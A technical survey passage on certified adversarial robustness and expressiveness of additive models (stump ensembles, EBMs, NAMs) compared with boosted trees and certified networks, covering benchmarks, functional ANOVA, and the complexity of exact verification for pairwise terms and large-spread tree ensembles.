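An ensemble of deeper trees can represent interactions and a stump ensemble cannot, so the difference in their robust errors estimates how much error additivity adds. The fairest comparison is between trees and stumps both trained on the bounded loss. Trees had lower robust error on seven of the eight tasks, and their average over all eight was 3.0 percentage points lower. When the stumps are trained on the exact loss instead, the average gap is 2.6 points.

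On some tasks, the stumps' higher robust error comes mostly from lower ordinary accuracy. For breast cancer, their robust error was 4.3 points higher than the trees', but their ordinary error was already 3.7 points higher, so the attacker flipped a similar share of decisions in both models. For the two speed limits, the stumps made slightly fewer ordinary errors than the trees, but the attacker flipped 14% of their decisions and only 7% of the trees'. Interactions seem to have improved robustness itself on that task.

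Combining features in pairs closes much of the gap on some tasks. Trees of depth two can only combine features in pairs, and an ensemble of them had a robust error of 4.8% on the digits 2 and 6, closing about four-fifths of the gap between stumps and trees of depth four. On breast cancer, its robust error was still 10.2%. More depth doesn't always help. In telling 100 speed limit signs from roadworks signs, trees of depth eight had a robust error of 10.6%, worse than either kind of robust stump.

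The tabular results are also statistically weak. The breast-cancer test set has 137 patients, so the 4.3-point gap represents six people. The diabetes test set has 154, and there the stumps trained on the exact loss beat the trees by six people. *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) retested single trees trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's method on 25 different splits of each dataset. On the breast-cancer data, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across splits. The RNA dataset is more dependable, with over 270,000 test examples, but its gap is only about one point. The digits 2 and 6 offer the clearest evidence, since a gap of 5.3 points on 1,990 images means about 105 more errors.

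The comparison is less clean because tuning on validation data produced very small additive models for two of the tabular tasks. The exact-loss model has two stumps for breast cancer and one for diabetes, while the corresponding tree models have 46 and 9 trees. On diabetes, the single stump, which applies one threshold to one measurement, had lower robust error than the tree model. That result is better evidence of how little those data can support at that ε than of how additive models perform in general.

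The training procedure can matter as much as the type of model. Guo and colleagues propose an O(n log n) method that directly minimises the number of training examples an attacker can make the model misclassify, instead of an exponential loss. For single trees on 18 datasets, its average robust accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 75.0% for Andriushchenko and Hein's method. This three-point difference is about the same as the average gap between stumps and trees. Better training for stumps might therefore close part of that gap, although it might improve boosted trees too.

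Image tasks are probably a misleading test of models that people mainly use on tabular data. Andriushchenko and Hein included images mostly to compare their results with other published ones. Their trees for the 100 speed-limit and roadworks signs relied on only a few pixels, so moving the sign by several pixels would make them fail. The certified error is correct for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, but it is a poor guide to how much a credit or medical model would gain from interactions.

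Without robust training, depth can make a model more fragile. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) reports that boosted models with shallower trees tended to be more robust, even when overall accuracy was similar. In Andriushchenko and Hein's ordinary models, robust error did not rise steadily with depth. On the diabetes data, it was 54.5% for stumps, 44.8% at depth two, 55.2% at depth four and 83.1% at depth eight. Interactions can make a model more robust, but they also add thresholds that may fall too close to the data.

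### The 2019 comparison with convolutional networks

Andriushchenko and Hein also compared their trees with convolutional networks, then the standard for images, that other researchers had trained for certified robustness. On all ten handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, the trees had a robust error of 12.5%. The best network, trained with interval bound propagation, had a certified upper bound of 8.05% on its robust error, but two others had bounds of 19.3% and 26.9%. On small pictures of clothing with ε = 0.1, the trees had 23.2% and the better of two networks had 30.7%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the trees had 74.7% and the best network had 68.0%.

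These results do not show that additive models can compete with networks, because the ten-class comparison included no stump ensembles. The trees for digits and clothing could be up to 30 splits deep, so a single rule could depend on 30 pixels jointly, and those for CIFAR-10 had a depth of four. The only evidence on stumps comes from the two-class tasks, where they were usually worse than trees.

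Andriushchenko and Hein concluded that certifiable networks were so "over-regularized" that they performed about as well as rules based on individual pixel values. Training the networks to keep the interval bounds tight had removed much of their advantage over simpler models. The conclusion was fair given the 2019 results, but whether it still holds depends on how much certified training has improved since.

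### Certified networks in 2026

Networks have improved slightly at both thresholds. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model misclassified or that the verifier could not certify, with ordinary error in brackets. The first two rows are from 2019. The rest are from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). AD-CERT is that paper's own method.

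| Model | Digits, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust boosted trees | 12.5 (2.7) | 74.7 (58.5) |
| Interval-bound training, 2019 | 8.1 (1.7) | 68.0 (50.5) |
| Interval-bound training, retuned | 6.2 (1.5) | 64.7 (51.5) |
| AD-CERT | 6.0 (1.2) | 64.2 (46.3) |
| SortNet | 6.6 (1.5) | 59.6 (45.2) |

Most of the improvement over the 2019 network on these two tasks came from better tuning of the old method. SortNet is the exception on CIFAR-10. Its architecture keeps its Lipschitz constant at 1, so a large enough margin certifies the prediction. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls networks of this general type the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SortNet still fails to give a correct and certified answer on about three in five images.

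Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reached a similar conclusion about interval-bound methods. They gave four methods the same tuning budget and compared the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy that each could achieve. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, all four, including the original method, contributed to the best set of trade-offs, and progress since the original had been marginal. The newer methods had a clearer advantage at smaller ε. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues certified 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images with AD-CERT, compared with 56.0% for the original method.

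Published network results are probably also somewhat too good, because Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set. Their examples include the benchmark that supplied most of the comparison figures for AD-CERT. When they tuned on separate CIFAR-10 validation images instead, every method did worse. Andriushchenko and Hein used separate validation data, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the trees.

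AD-CERT shows that making a network certifiable can lower its accuracy on clean images. Melis and colleagues first train a teacher network on attacked images. They then train a second network of the same design with a two-part loss. One part rewards it for matching the teacher's answers to clean images even when its own input is under attack, and the other penalises weak interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher classified 73.6% of clean images correctly and 42.0% under a strong set of attacks, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The second network had a certified accuracy of 35.8%, but it classified only 53.7% of clean images correctly.

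Giving less weight to the interval bounds makes the second network more accurate and harder to attack. In tests on another image dataset, reducing this weight also improved certified accuracy at first, but certified accuracy then fell sharply because the bounds became too loose to prove robustness. A stump ensemble avoids this problem when attacks are confined to a box, because its verifier is exact whatever the training method. Making the ensemble more robust can still reduce its accuracy, but proving that robustness requires no further loss. This advantage is of little use on photographs if the model can't recognise the object.

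### Certified results on tabular data

In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein found no established tabular datasets on which to compare their models with robust networks. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) has since tested eight kinds of tree ensemble on six mostly tabular datasets with an exact verifier. The table gives the median robust accuracy in percent for four of them. Groot trains robust random forests. The bracketed figures in the last column are the ordinary accuracy of Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting method.

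| Dataset | Ordinary boosted trees | Ordinary random forest | Groot forest | Robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 84 | 86 | 86 | 83 (94) |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 80 | 83 | 92 | 90 (92) |
| German credit | 66 | 70 | 69 | 72 (73) |
| Census income | 81 | 84 | 84 | 85 (85) |
| Malware | 45 | 41 | 58 | 60 (60) |
| Payment fraud | 3 | 10 | 76 | 78 (78) |

Robust boosting did at least as well as the other three on four of the six datasets, including German credit. Gerlach and colleagues describe it as a method for boosting stumps, but they also tuned tree depth, so some of these models may not be additive. Training was slow. On the fraud data, which had at most 10,000 examples, it took 47 minutes, compared with 2.5 seconds for a Groot forest. But the verifier was often faster on the boosted models than on the forests, by up to a factor of ten.

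The accuracies depend heavily on ε. Gerlach and colleagues chose ε for each dataset so that an ordinary random forest should lose about a tenth of its accuracy, which gave 0.06 for German credit and 0.00015 for the fraud data. The calibration did not carry over well to the fraud data, where the forest in the final comparison fell from 77% to 10%. On census income, the ordinary forest lost only one point, so the test could hardly distinguish the methods.

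A model that always predicts the more common class has equal ordinary and robust accuracy, so the equal scores on the malware and fraud data may also be less impressive than they look. Gerlach and colleagues warn that models can gain robustness by favouring that class, and suspect that some of the ordinary boosted models did so on the fraud data. Measuring robust accuracy separately for each class would show whether this happened.

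Work on tabular neural networks mostly measures robustness with attacks. For example, *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests deep networks with a combination of gradient and search attacks. These results are therefore not directly comparable with exact robustness figures for trees.

There appears to be no published comparison of certified robustness that includes EBMs or NAMs alongside current certified networks or robust trees. Robust stumps are the closest evidence for EBMs. An EBM without pairwise terms can represent the same step functions if its bins have edges at the right thresholds, so some EBM could match the stumps' 9.1% robust error on the digits 2 and 6. However, the standard EBM algorithm doesn't favor such a model, because its loss ignores how close a step is to the data. The stumps are weaker evidence for NAMs, whose components are continuous. A network that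 learns a gradual slope will respond to small input changes differently from a step function, so the stump results can't predict how well robust training would work for NAMs.

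## What can an additive model not express, and what does that cost?

Robust stumps have higher certified error than robust trees, which is one sign of what additive models give up. Part of this loss follows from the definition. In an additive model, changing one feature from a to a′ changes the score by the same amount whatever the values of the other features. Conversely, if every combination of feature values can occur, any function with this property is a sum of single-feature functions. An additive model can therefore express exactly those scores in which no feature's effect depends on another feature.

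### The exclusive-or task

In the exclusive-or task, two features each equal 1 or −1, and the class depends on whether they are the same (+1) or different (−1). Every additive score F satisfies

F(1, 1) + F(−1, −1) = F(1, −1) + F(−1, 1),

because each side contains the constant twice and each of g1(1), g1(−1), g2(1) and g2(−1) once. To get all four inputs right, F would have to make the left side positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. Three out of four is possible: x1 + x2 − 1 has the wrong sign only at (−1, −1). More data, finer bins or larger component networks cannot improve on that, whereas a single tree of depth two gets all four right. If the class is the product of ten such features instead of two, the best additive classifier is right on only 62% of inputs.

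The argument extends to an exact test for any finite set of examples. Suppose we can weight the examples so that each feature, taken alone, has the same distribution in both classes. The average additive score is then the same in both classes, so no additive model can put one class above zero and the other below. Linear-programming duality shows that if no such weighting exists, some additive model classifies every example correctly. In the exclusive-or task, equal weights are enough, since each feature equals 1 in half of the examples in each class.

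An additive classifier can apply many rules that involve interactions, because only the sign of its score matters. For binary features, the rule "both features must be 1" involves an interaction, but the additive score x1 + x2 − 1 is positive only when both are 1. For positive features, x1·x2 exceeds 6 exactly when log x1 + log x2 exceeds log 6, so an additive model can apply that rule too.

### Functional ANOVA

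When the task is to predict a number, the loss has an exact size. The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition splits a function of independent features into a constant, single-feature terms, pairwise terms and so on:

f = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + …

Here f0 is the average of f. The term fi is the average of f with xi held fixed, minus f0. The pairwise term fij is the average of f with xi and xj held fixed, minus f0, fi and fj, and higher terms follow the same pattern. Each term then averages to zero over each of its own features. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe this condition as a way to make the decomposition unique. It also makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. A term's share of that variance is its Sobol index.

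The additive function closest to f is f0 + Σ fi, and its mean squared error is the total variance of the interaction terms. If the outcome also contains random noise, every additive model has an expected squared error of at least the interaction variance plus the noise variance.

In the exclusive-or task, f = x1·x2 and both single-feature terms are zero, so all the variance comes from the interaction. The additive model with the lowest squared error is the constant zero, which explains none of the variance, but another additive model gets three of the four signs right. The lower bound on squared error therefore doesn't translate directly into a lower bound on classification error.

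An additive model can miss much of the same product or almost none of it, depending on the range of the features. If both features have mean m and deviate from it by u1 and u2, their product is m² + m·u1 + m·u2 + u1·u2, and only the last term is an interaction. The table gives that term's share of the product's variance when both features are spread evenly over a range.

| Range of both features | Share of variance in the interaction |
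|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 100% |
| 0 to 1 | 14% |
| 1 to 2 | 1.8% |

Correlation between features can also reduce the error from leaving out interactions. The ANOVA terms are then no longer uncorrelated, and the lowest possible error is that of the best additive fit to the data. For two normally distributed features with mean zero and a correlation of 0.9, curves in x1² and x2² explain 99% of the variance of x1·x2, but only as long as the features stay correlated in this way. If the features are uncorrelated, the curves explain none of the variance.

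### The cost depends on the choice of features

Whether a rule contains an interaction depends on which columns the model receives. An additive model can solve the exclusive-or task with a single component if it receives the product x1·x2 as a third column. A loan score that drops steeply once debt payments reach 40% of income is additive only if the lender supplies the debt-to-income ratio as a column. The certificate then has to account for how the ratio depends on debt payments and income.

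Changing the scale of the outcome can also help. Newton's law of gravitation multiplies two masses and divides by the square of a distance. The logarithm of the force is a sum of three single-feature terms, so an additive model can represent it exactly.

Additive models are poorly suited to raw pixels, because the meaning of one pixel depends on its neighbours. Suppose a collection contains only black-and-white images, with pixels coded as −1 and 1, and every image also appears as an inverted copy with the same label. An additive model's scores for an image and its inverted copy add up to the same constant for every pair. If that constant is positive, at least one image in each pair has a positive score, so the model misclassifies at least half of the negative class. If the constant is negative, the model misclassifies at least half of the positive class. With equally common classes, accuracy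 can't exceed 75%, even if a person could easily tell the classes apart.

Tabular data are usually closer to the loan example, because people have already chosen columns that mean something on their own, often including some ratios and totals. Experiments are needed to measure how much interactions between these columns add.

### Measured accuracy on tabular data

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison that includes EBMs. They reviewed 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51, of which 30 are for binary classification, eight for multiclass classification and 13 for regression. They tested 16 kinds of model, most with a default setting and 200 random ones, and also combined the predictions from each model's best settings. The developers of EBMs chose the range of settings to try for EBMs, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain their results.

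The EBMs in this benchmark probably contain some pairwise terms, since Erickson and colleagues credit the method partly to a paper on pairwise interactions. The comparison may therefore understate how much performance a strictly additive model would lose. The benchmark includes no NAMs.

Its main ranking uses Elo ratings, which depend on how often one model beats another. An untuned random forest is fixed at 1000, and a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. With tuning and blending, EBMs reached 1292. LightGBM and CatBoost, two libraries for boosted trees, reached 1532 and 1489, and the best neural network reached 1569. Random forests reached 1201 and linear models 919. With a 240-point deficit, an EBM would be expected to beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five.

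Elo does not show how large the defeats are. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) notes that Elo gives each evaluation equal influence and ignores differences in scale between measures. Losing by a difference in the third decimal place therefore counts as much as losing with twice the error. The next table gives results for nine of the datasets. Some rows give AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other rows give root-mean-square error, where lower is better. The last column gives the best result from any one kind of model.

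| Dataset | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (HELOC), AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit-card default, AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Coupons offered to drivers, AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Health insurance expenses, error | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,499 |
| Concrete strength, error | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
| Diamond prices, error | 1,144 | 612 | 519 | 510 |
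| Miami house prices, error | 17,554 | 9,823 | 7,961 | 7,711 |
| Airfoil noise, error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Protein structure, error | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

EBMs did almost as well as the best model on the two credit datasets, and they were the best model on insurance expenses. On protein structure, their mean squared error was 17.9, compared with 8.5 for the best model, so more than half of that error was avoidable. Curved components still helped on protein structure, where EBMs achieved about half of LightGBM's improvement over a linear model. On airfoil noise, they achieved 85% of that improvement.

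The pattern extends beyond these nine. On at least 22 of the 30 two-class datasets, the EBMs' AUC was no more than 0.005 below LightGBM's, and on several it was higher. On at least seven of the 13 datasets with a numerical outcome, the EBMs' error was more than 7% higher than LightGBM's. One reason may be that AUC depends only on how the model ranks the cases, so an additive score can miss an interaction without changing much of the ranking.

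The size of the gap also seems to depend on the type of data. Gaps are small for loan defaults, bank customer behaviour and similar human outcomes, where much of the variation may be unpredictable from the recorded columns. On HELOC, a linear model is already close to the best result, so interactions can add little. Gaps are large for several physical measurements and for house prices, where features plausibly act together. For instance, it takes both latitude and longitude to identify a home's neighbourhood.

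Additive models tend to have an advantage on small datasets, because estimating interactions takes data. Fang and colleagues prove that if the true function is additive with p components of limited slope, their version of an EBM reaches a squared error of order p·n^(−2/3) with n examples, the best possible rate. For an arbitrary function of ten features with limited slope, the best possible rate is n^(−1/6). Halving the error takes about three times as much data in the first case and 64 times as much in the second. But a small dataset doesn't guarantee this advantage. The airfoil data have only 1,503 examples and one of the largest gaps.

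The strongest competitors have improved since 2025. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many tables, and they can make predictions for a new table without further training. TabPFNv2 led on the smaller datasets in Erickson and colleagues' original comparison. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a later ranking of 99 methods on the classification datasets, in which the tuned and blended version of TabPFNv2 had an average rank of 50.5. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a leaderboard of 109 entries, with newer models such as LimiX-2-1016 and Seldon near the top. The gap between EBMs and the best available model has therefore probably grown, at least on datasets where predictions could still be improved.

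Additive models compare better against other interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretable models on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with two classes. On the datasets with numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best, followed by an additive neural network called IGANN. Linear models were near the bottom. On the two-class datasets, EBMs had only a slight lead and most other methods overlapped. These results show how much curved components improve on a linear model, but not how much a model loses by leaving out interactions, because the study includes no boosted ensembles or deep networks for comparison.

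Both benchmarks also exclude datasets generated from known formulas. Billa and colleagues removed them because many come from exact physics equations, which could favour models suited to those formulas. Erickson and colleagues wanted real prediction tasks, and also excluded data derived from images. These choices are sensible for a practical benchmark, but they remove some of the cases where additivity is likely to reduce accuracy most. Erickson and colleagues also added no engineered features, and acknowledge that adding them could change the ranking. This omission may instead disadvantage EBMs, since a well-chosen ratio would probably help an EBM more than a boosted ensemble that can already approximate it.

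### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability?

Several researchers deny that interpretability noticeably reduces performance on tabular data. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, write that sparse additive models have performance "essentially identical to black box models on most tabular datasets". Fang and colleagues cite the developers of EBMs as claiming that EBMs with a suitable additive structure perform comparably to the best boosting methods. Billa and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between interpretability and performance.

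*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, older than EBMs, which found that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The HELOC figures fit that finding, since the linear model achieves 95% of the best result, measured as AUC above guessing. On the coupon data, the linear model achieves only 67% and the EBM 87%.

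Zhang and colleagues point out that additive tree models were less accurate than random forests, which led researchers to add interactions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that additive models perform worse on datasets dominated by interactions among many features, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. Fang and colleagues themselves say that interpretable models "can sacrifice performance".

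Much of the disagreement is about the word "most". Erickson and colleagues' results support Zhong and colleagues' claim for two-class tabular problems, where an EBM usually comes close enough to boosted trees that many users would not notice the difference. For numerical outcomes, the claim fails on more than half of the datasets if a 7% larger error counts as a real difference. A small average gap also doesn't help someone whose data resemble the protein dataset. The practical test is to train a boosted ensemble on the same data and compare, which takes little effort.

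A gap may be small because the EBMs include pairwise terms, in which case it is little evidence about purely additive models, which are the easiest to certify. Settling this would require results for EBMs with and without those terms on the same datasets.

### What omitted interactions do to the shape plots

Leaving out an interaction also changes the remaining components, because training adjusts them to capture as much of the missing term as they can. With independent features and squared error, each component fits the feature's average effect across the population, which may not match its effect on any individual.

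Suppose a drug lowers a risk score by 2 in patients with a certain gene variant and raises it by 1 in everyone else. If half the patients carry the variant, an additive model gives the drug a contribution of −0.5 relative to no drug, and the drug looks mildly beneficial for everyone in the shape plot. At a hospital where only 20% carry the variant, the same training would give +0.4, and the drug would look mildly harmful. The drug works the same way at both hospitals, and neither plot is right for either group. If the two effects were equal and opposite and the groups were the same size, the plot would be flat, as both plots are in the exclusive-or task, and the drug would seem irrelevant.

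An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the same problem with continuous features. The true function is

f = min(x1, x2) − 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2,

where the two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. A small increase in whichever feature is lower raises f at a rate of 0.9 per unit. A small increase in the higher one lowers f at a rate of 0.1. Since min(x1, x2) equals half the sum of the features minus half the distance between them, f can also be written as

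f = 0.4·x1 + 0.4·x2 − ½·|x1 − x2|.

The best additive fit is very nearly 0.4·x1 + 0.4·x2 plus a constant, so both shape plots rise at about 0.4 per unit. That rate is the average of 0.9 and −0.1, and it is not the true rate for any input. For about half of the inputs, the plot for x1 slopes in the wrong direction.

Zhang and colleagues trained NAMs on this function with a penalty for correlation between the components, which other researchers had proposed to make interpretation easier. A stronger penalty reduced the correlation, but the components still depended on each other nonlinearly, and it remained hard to tell what each feature contributed.

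In all these cases, the plots describe the model exactly and any certificate for it remains valid, but it is a mistake to read the plots as a description of patients or applicants, even when the model is highly accurate. In the earlier example of the product x1·x2 with a correlation of 0.9, the additive model explains 99% of the variance, so a comparison with boosted trees might reveal almost nothing wrong. Yet both shape plots are U-shaped, while the true effect of x1, for any fixed x2, is a straight line that rises when x2 is positive and falls when it is negative.

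## Can expressiveness be added back without losing the certificate?

An additive model is easy to certify over a box because no two of its terms share a feature. Interactions reintroduce some sharing, and how hard the model is to verify depends on how they are arranged. Some arrangements allow an exact certificate with little extra computation, while others make the model nearly as hard to verify as a deep network.

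### Terms for pairs of features

The smallest extension adds terms for selected pairs of features, as many EBMs do:

F(x) = c + Σ gi(xi) + Σ gij(xi, xj).

A reader can still inspect every term, because a heat map can display each gij. Pair terms can recover much of the robustness that stumps lack, as the depth-two trees did on the digits 2 and 6.

Adding the terms' separate minima still gives a sound lower bound, but the bound is loose when terms share a feature. Suppose one term depends on x1 and x2, and another on x2 and x3. The first equals 3 when x2 is low and −1 when x2 is high, whatever x1 is. The second equals −1 when x2 is low and 3 when x2 is high, whatever x3 is. The true score is always 2, but the separate minima add up to −2.

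The verifier can solve this problem by subtracting a function of x2 from one term and adding it to the other. Any such function leaves the score unchanged. Here, the verifier subtracts 2 from the first term when x2 is low and adds 2 to it when x2 is high, and does the reverse to the second term. Both terms now equal 1 everywhere, and their minima add up to the correct value of 2. Linear programming can find the best transfers for a whole model.

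The interaction graph has a dot for each feature and a line for each pair term. If it has no loops, the best transfers always give the exact minimum. If it has a loop, their bound can be below the true minimum. For example, suppose three features can each be low or high, and each of the three pairs has a term that adds 1 when both features are at the same level and 0 otherwise. At least two of the three features must be at the same level, so the true minimum is 1, but the best transfers only give a bound of 0.

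Loops can make exact certification NP-hard, even in a box. This follows from three-colouring, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Each vertex becomes a feature whose interval covers three bins, one per colour. Each edge becomes a pair term that adds 1 when its two features are in matching bins, and the constant is −½. An input with every feature in its first bin has a positive score. The attacker can make the score negative exactly when a valid colouring exists, so a fast complete verifier would also solve the colouring problem.

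### Exact certificates for tree-like graphs

When the interaction graph is a tree, dynamic programming finds the exact minimum quickly. The verifier picks a feature with only one neighbour. For each piece of the neighbour's range, it computes the lowest possible sum of the feature's own component and the pair term. It adds these sums to the neighbour's component, deletes the feature and repeats until one feature is left. In the example with the true score of 2, deleting x1 and x3 leaves x2 with a total of 2 at both levels.

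If every feature has k pieces, each deletion compares k² combinations, so a tree with d features takes about d·k² steps. In a graph with loops, a feature may have several neighbours when the verifier deletes it. The verifier must then compute a total for every combination of their pieces and treat those neighbours as connected to one another from then on. The treewidth w is the largest number of neighbours any feature has when it is deleted, under the best possible deletion order. The method takes about d·k^(w+1) steps. The table gives approximate step counts for 20 features with ten pieces each.

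| Pair terms | Treewidth | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| A tree | 1 | 2,000 |
| A single loop | 2 | 20,000 |
| All ten pairs among five features | 4 | 2 million |
| All 190 pairs | 19 | More than 10^20 |

Ten pair terms cannot produce a treewidth above 4, whichever features they join, so an EBM with only a few pair terms remains practical to certify exactly. The number of pieces also depends on the box, because a feature's bins count only if they overlap its interval. If a feature cannot leave its current bin, or the attacker cannot change it, each of its pair terms becomes a function of the other feature alone. A small ε can therefore remove most of the lines from the graph for a particular input.

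The method requires each feature's pieces to line up across all the terms that use it. An EBM's staircases and grids meet this condition. A pair term computed by a ReLU network doesn't, because the network divides the plane into polygons whose edges can run in any direction. The verifier would have to approximate that term on a grid and account for the approximation error.

### Tree ensembles with widely spaced thresholds

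*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) limits where trees can split rather than which features can interact. A tree may be deep and combine many features, but if two different trees split on the same feature, their thresholds must be more than 2ε apart, where ε is the attacker's limit. Calzavara and colleagues call an ensemble that meets this condition "large-spread".

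An attacker can move a feature only within an interval of width 2ε, which is too narrow to contain thresholds from two trees. Changing one feature can therefore affect at most one tree.

Without this condition, attacks on different trees can conflict. In an example from Calzavara and colleagues, three trees vote on an input with x1 = 11, and the attacker can move x1 by up to 2. The first tree votes wrongly if x1 falls to 10, and the second if x1 rises above 12. The attacker can fool either tree but not both, so the majority stays correct. A verifier that checked each tree separately would count two possible failures out of three and could not certify the decision.

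In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees use different features, so the attacker can combine them without conflict. The minimum over a box therefore splits again, into one minimum per tree, and the tree-by-tree bound that Andriushchenko and Hein use for boosted trees is exact.

For ensembles that decide by majority vote, this approach also handles shared budgets. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest change that makes it vote wrongly. Suppose an ensemble has five trees, and the squared distances needed to fool four of them are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, while the fifth can't be fooled. The attacker needs three wrong votes, and the three smallest squared distances add up to 0.07. An ℓ2 budget of 0.25 allows only 0.0625, so the decision is robust. Choosing the trees with the smallest distances is optimal because every tree has one vote, which makes this an easy case of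 the Knapsack problem in which all items have the same value. For m trees with N nodes in total, the check takes O(N + m log m) time under any ℓp norm.

### Which norms stay hard for boosted trees?

Boosted trees add up numerical scores, so changing one tree's output can affect the prediction more than changing another's. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the large-spread condition to these models. For ensembles that meet this condition, the tree-by-tree bound is exact when the allowed perturbations form a box, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

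With an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, the problem is NP-hard again. This follows from the Knapsack argument for stump ensembles, which uses one stump per feature, because an ensemble in which no two trees share a feature is always large-spread. The paper's verifier handles these norms by dynamic programming over the budget, much as Wang and colleagues do for stumps. Both methods can round the amount of budget each change uses, but they are then no longer complete.

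The paper also states that ℓ0 verification is NP-hard for large-spread boosted trees, but its proof is wrong. The proof starts from a problem about sums of whole numbers and represents each number s by a tree with s features. A number with 30 digits would need about 10^30 features, so the conversion does not take polynomial time. The paper's algorithm takes time proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the number of features the attacker may change. Since the last of these never needs to exceed the total number of features, ℓ0 verification takes polynomial time.

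The condition is stricter for ℓ0, however. An attacker who can set a feature to any value can cross every threshold on it, no matter how far apart the thresholds are, so no two trees in the ensemble can use the same feature.

### Accuracy, robustness and run time

Ordinary training doesn't produce large-spread ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees from their ordinary random forests broke the large-spread condition, apparently because the trees reused the same thresholds on important features. Their algorithm trains more trees than it needs and adds them one at a time, starting with those that conflict least. It pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and discards a tree if the conflicts persist. The boosted version instead prevents each new tree from using any threshold too close to one in an earlier tree.

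The table compares ordinary and large-spread ensembles at the strongest attack tested for each case. All values are percentages. A range means the verifier timed out on some inputs to the ordinary model.

| Model, data and attack | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, T-shirts and dresses, box of 0.015 | 96 | 92 | 50–52 | 89 |
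| Forest, digits 2 and 6, box of 0.015 | 99 | 99 | 62–72 | 94 |
| Forest, malware, box of 0.015 | 98 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Forest, web spam, box of 0.0006 | 94 | 85 | 81 | 82 |
| Boosted, T-shirts and dresses, box of 0.015 | 97 | 97 | 47–89 | 88 |
| Boosted, digits 2 and 6, box of 0.03 | 99 | 99 | 75–95 | 97 |
| Boosted, web spam, box of 0.0008 | 99 | 99 | 61–97 | 96 |
| Boosted, digits 2 and 6, three pixels | 99 | 99 | 23–65 | 96 |
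| Boosted, web spam, three features | 99 | 96 | Unknown | 79 |

The forests lost nine or ten points of accuracy on malware and spam. The boosted models lost none under the ℓ∞ norm and at most three points under other norms, perhaps because each new tree can correct the errors of the previous ones. Robust accuracy was usually higher than in ordinary models, since one changed feature can no longer change the predictions of several trees at once. One exception was the clothing images with an ℓ1 budget of 0.15, where the large-spread boosted model had a robust accuracy of 66%, compared with 72% for the ordinary one.

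On the digits, the specialised verifier took 129 seconds to check a large-spread forest of 101 trees on the whole test set. SILVA, an established verifier, took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 190 images undecided, or 166 when allowed ten minutes per image. The two forests are different models, so the speed comes from the restriction on the trees as well as from the verifier. Ordinary ensembles are not always slow to verify. For some boosted models of the digits, SILVA was as fast as the specialised verifier or faster.

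The experiments use small boxes, and the restriction tightens quickly as ε grows. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, up to 34 trees can split on it when ε = 0.015, but only two can when ε = 0.3. Andriushchenko and Hein used a box of 0.3 for digits, where the robust thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7. No two thresholds in that range are more than 0.6 apart, so only one tree could split on each pixel. The results above do not show how much accuracy would remain under that limit.

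Large-spread ensembles recover interactions and keep an exact certificate in a box, but they lose the shape plots, since nobody can read 101 trees of depth six as a set of curves. Trees of depth two would be easier to display because each contributes only single-feature and pairwise terms. The spacing condition would then allow fast verification even when the treewidth is too large for dynamic programming.

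### Sums over image patches

Separability also holds when each term takes a group of features, provided the groups do not overlap. A lender could use one network for an applicant's income and debts and another for the credit history, then add the two scores. The minimum total score over a box would be the sum of the two networks' separate minima. Finding each minimum would still be a neural network verification problem, but a smaller one than verifying a single network that takes all the inputs.

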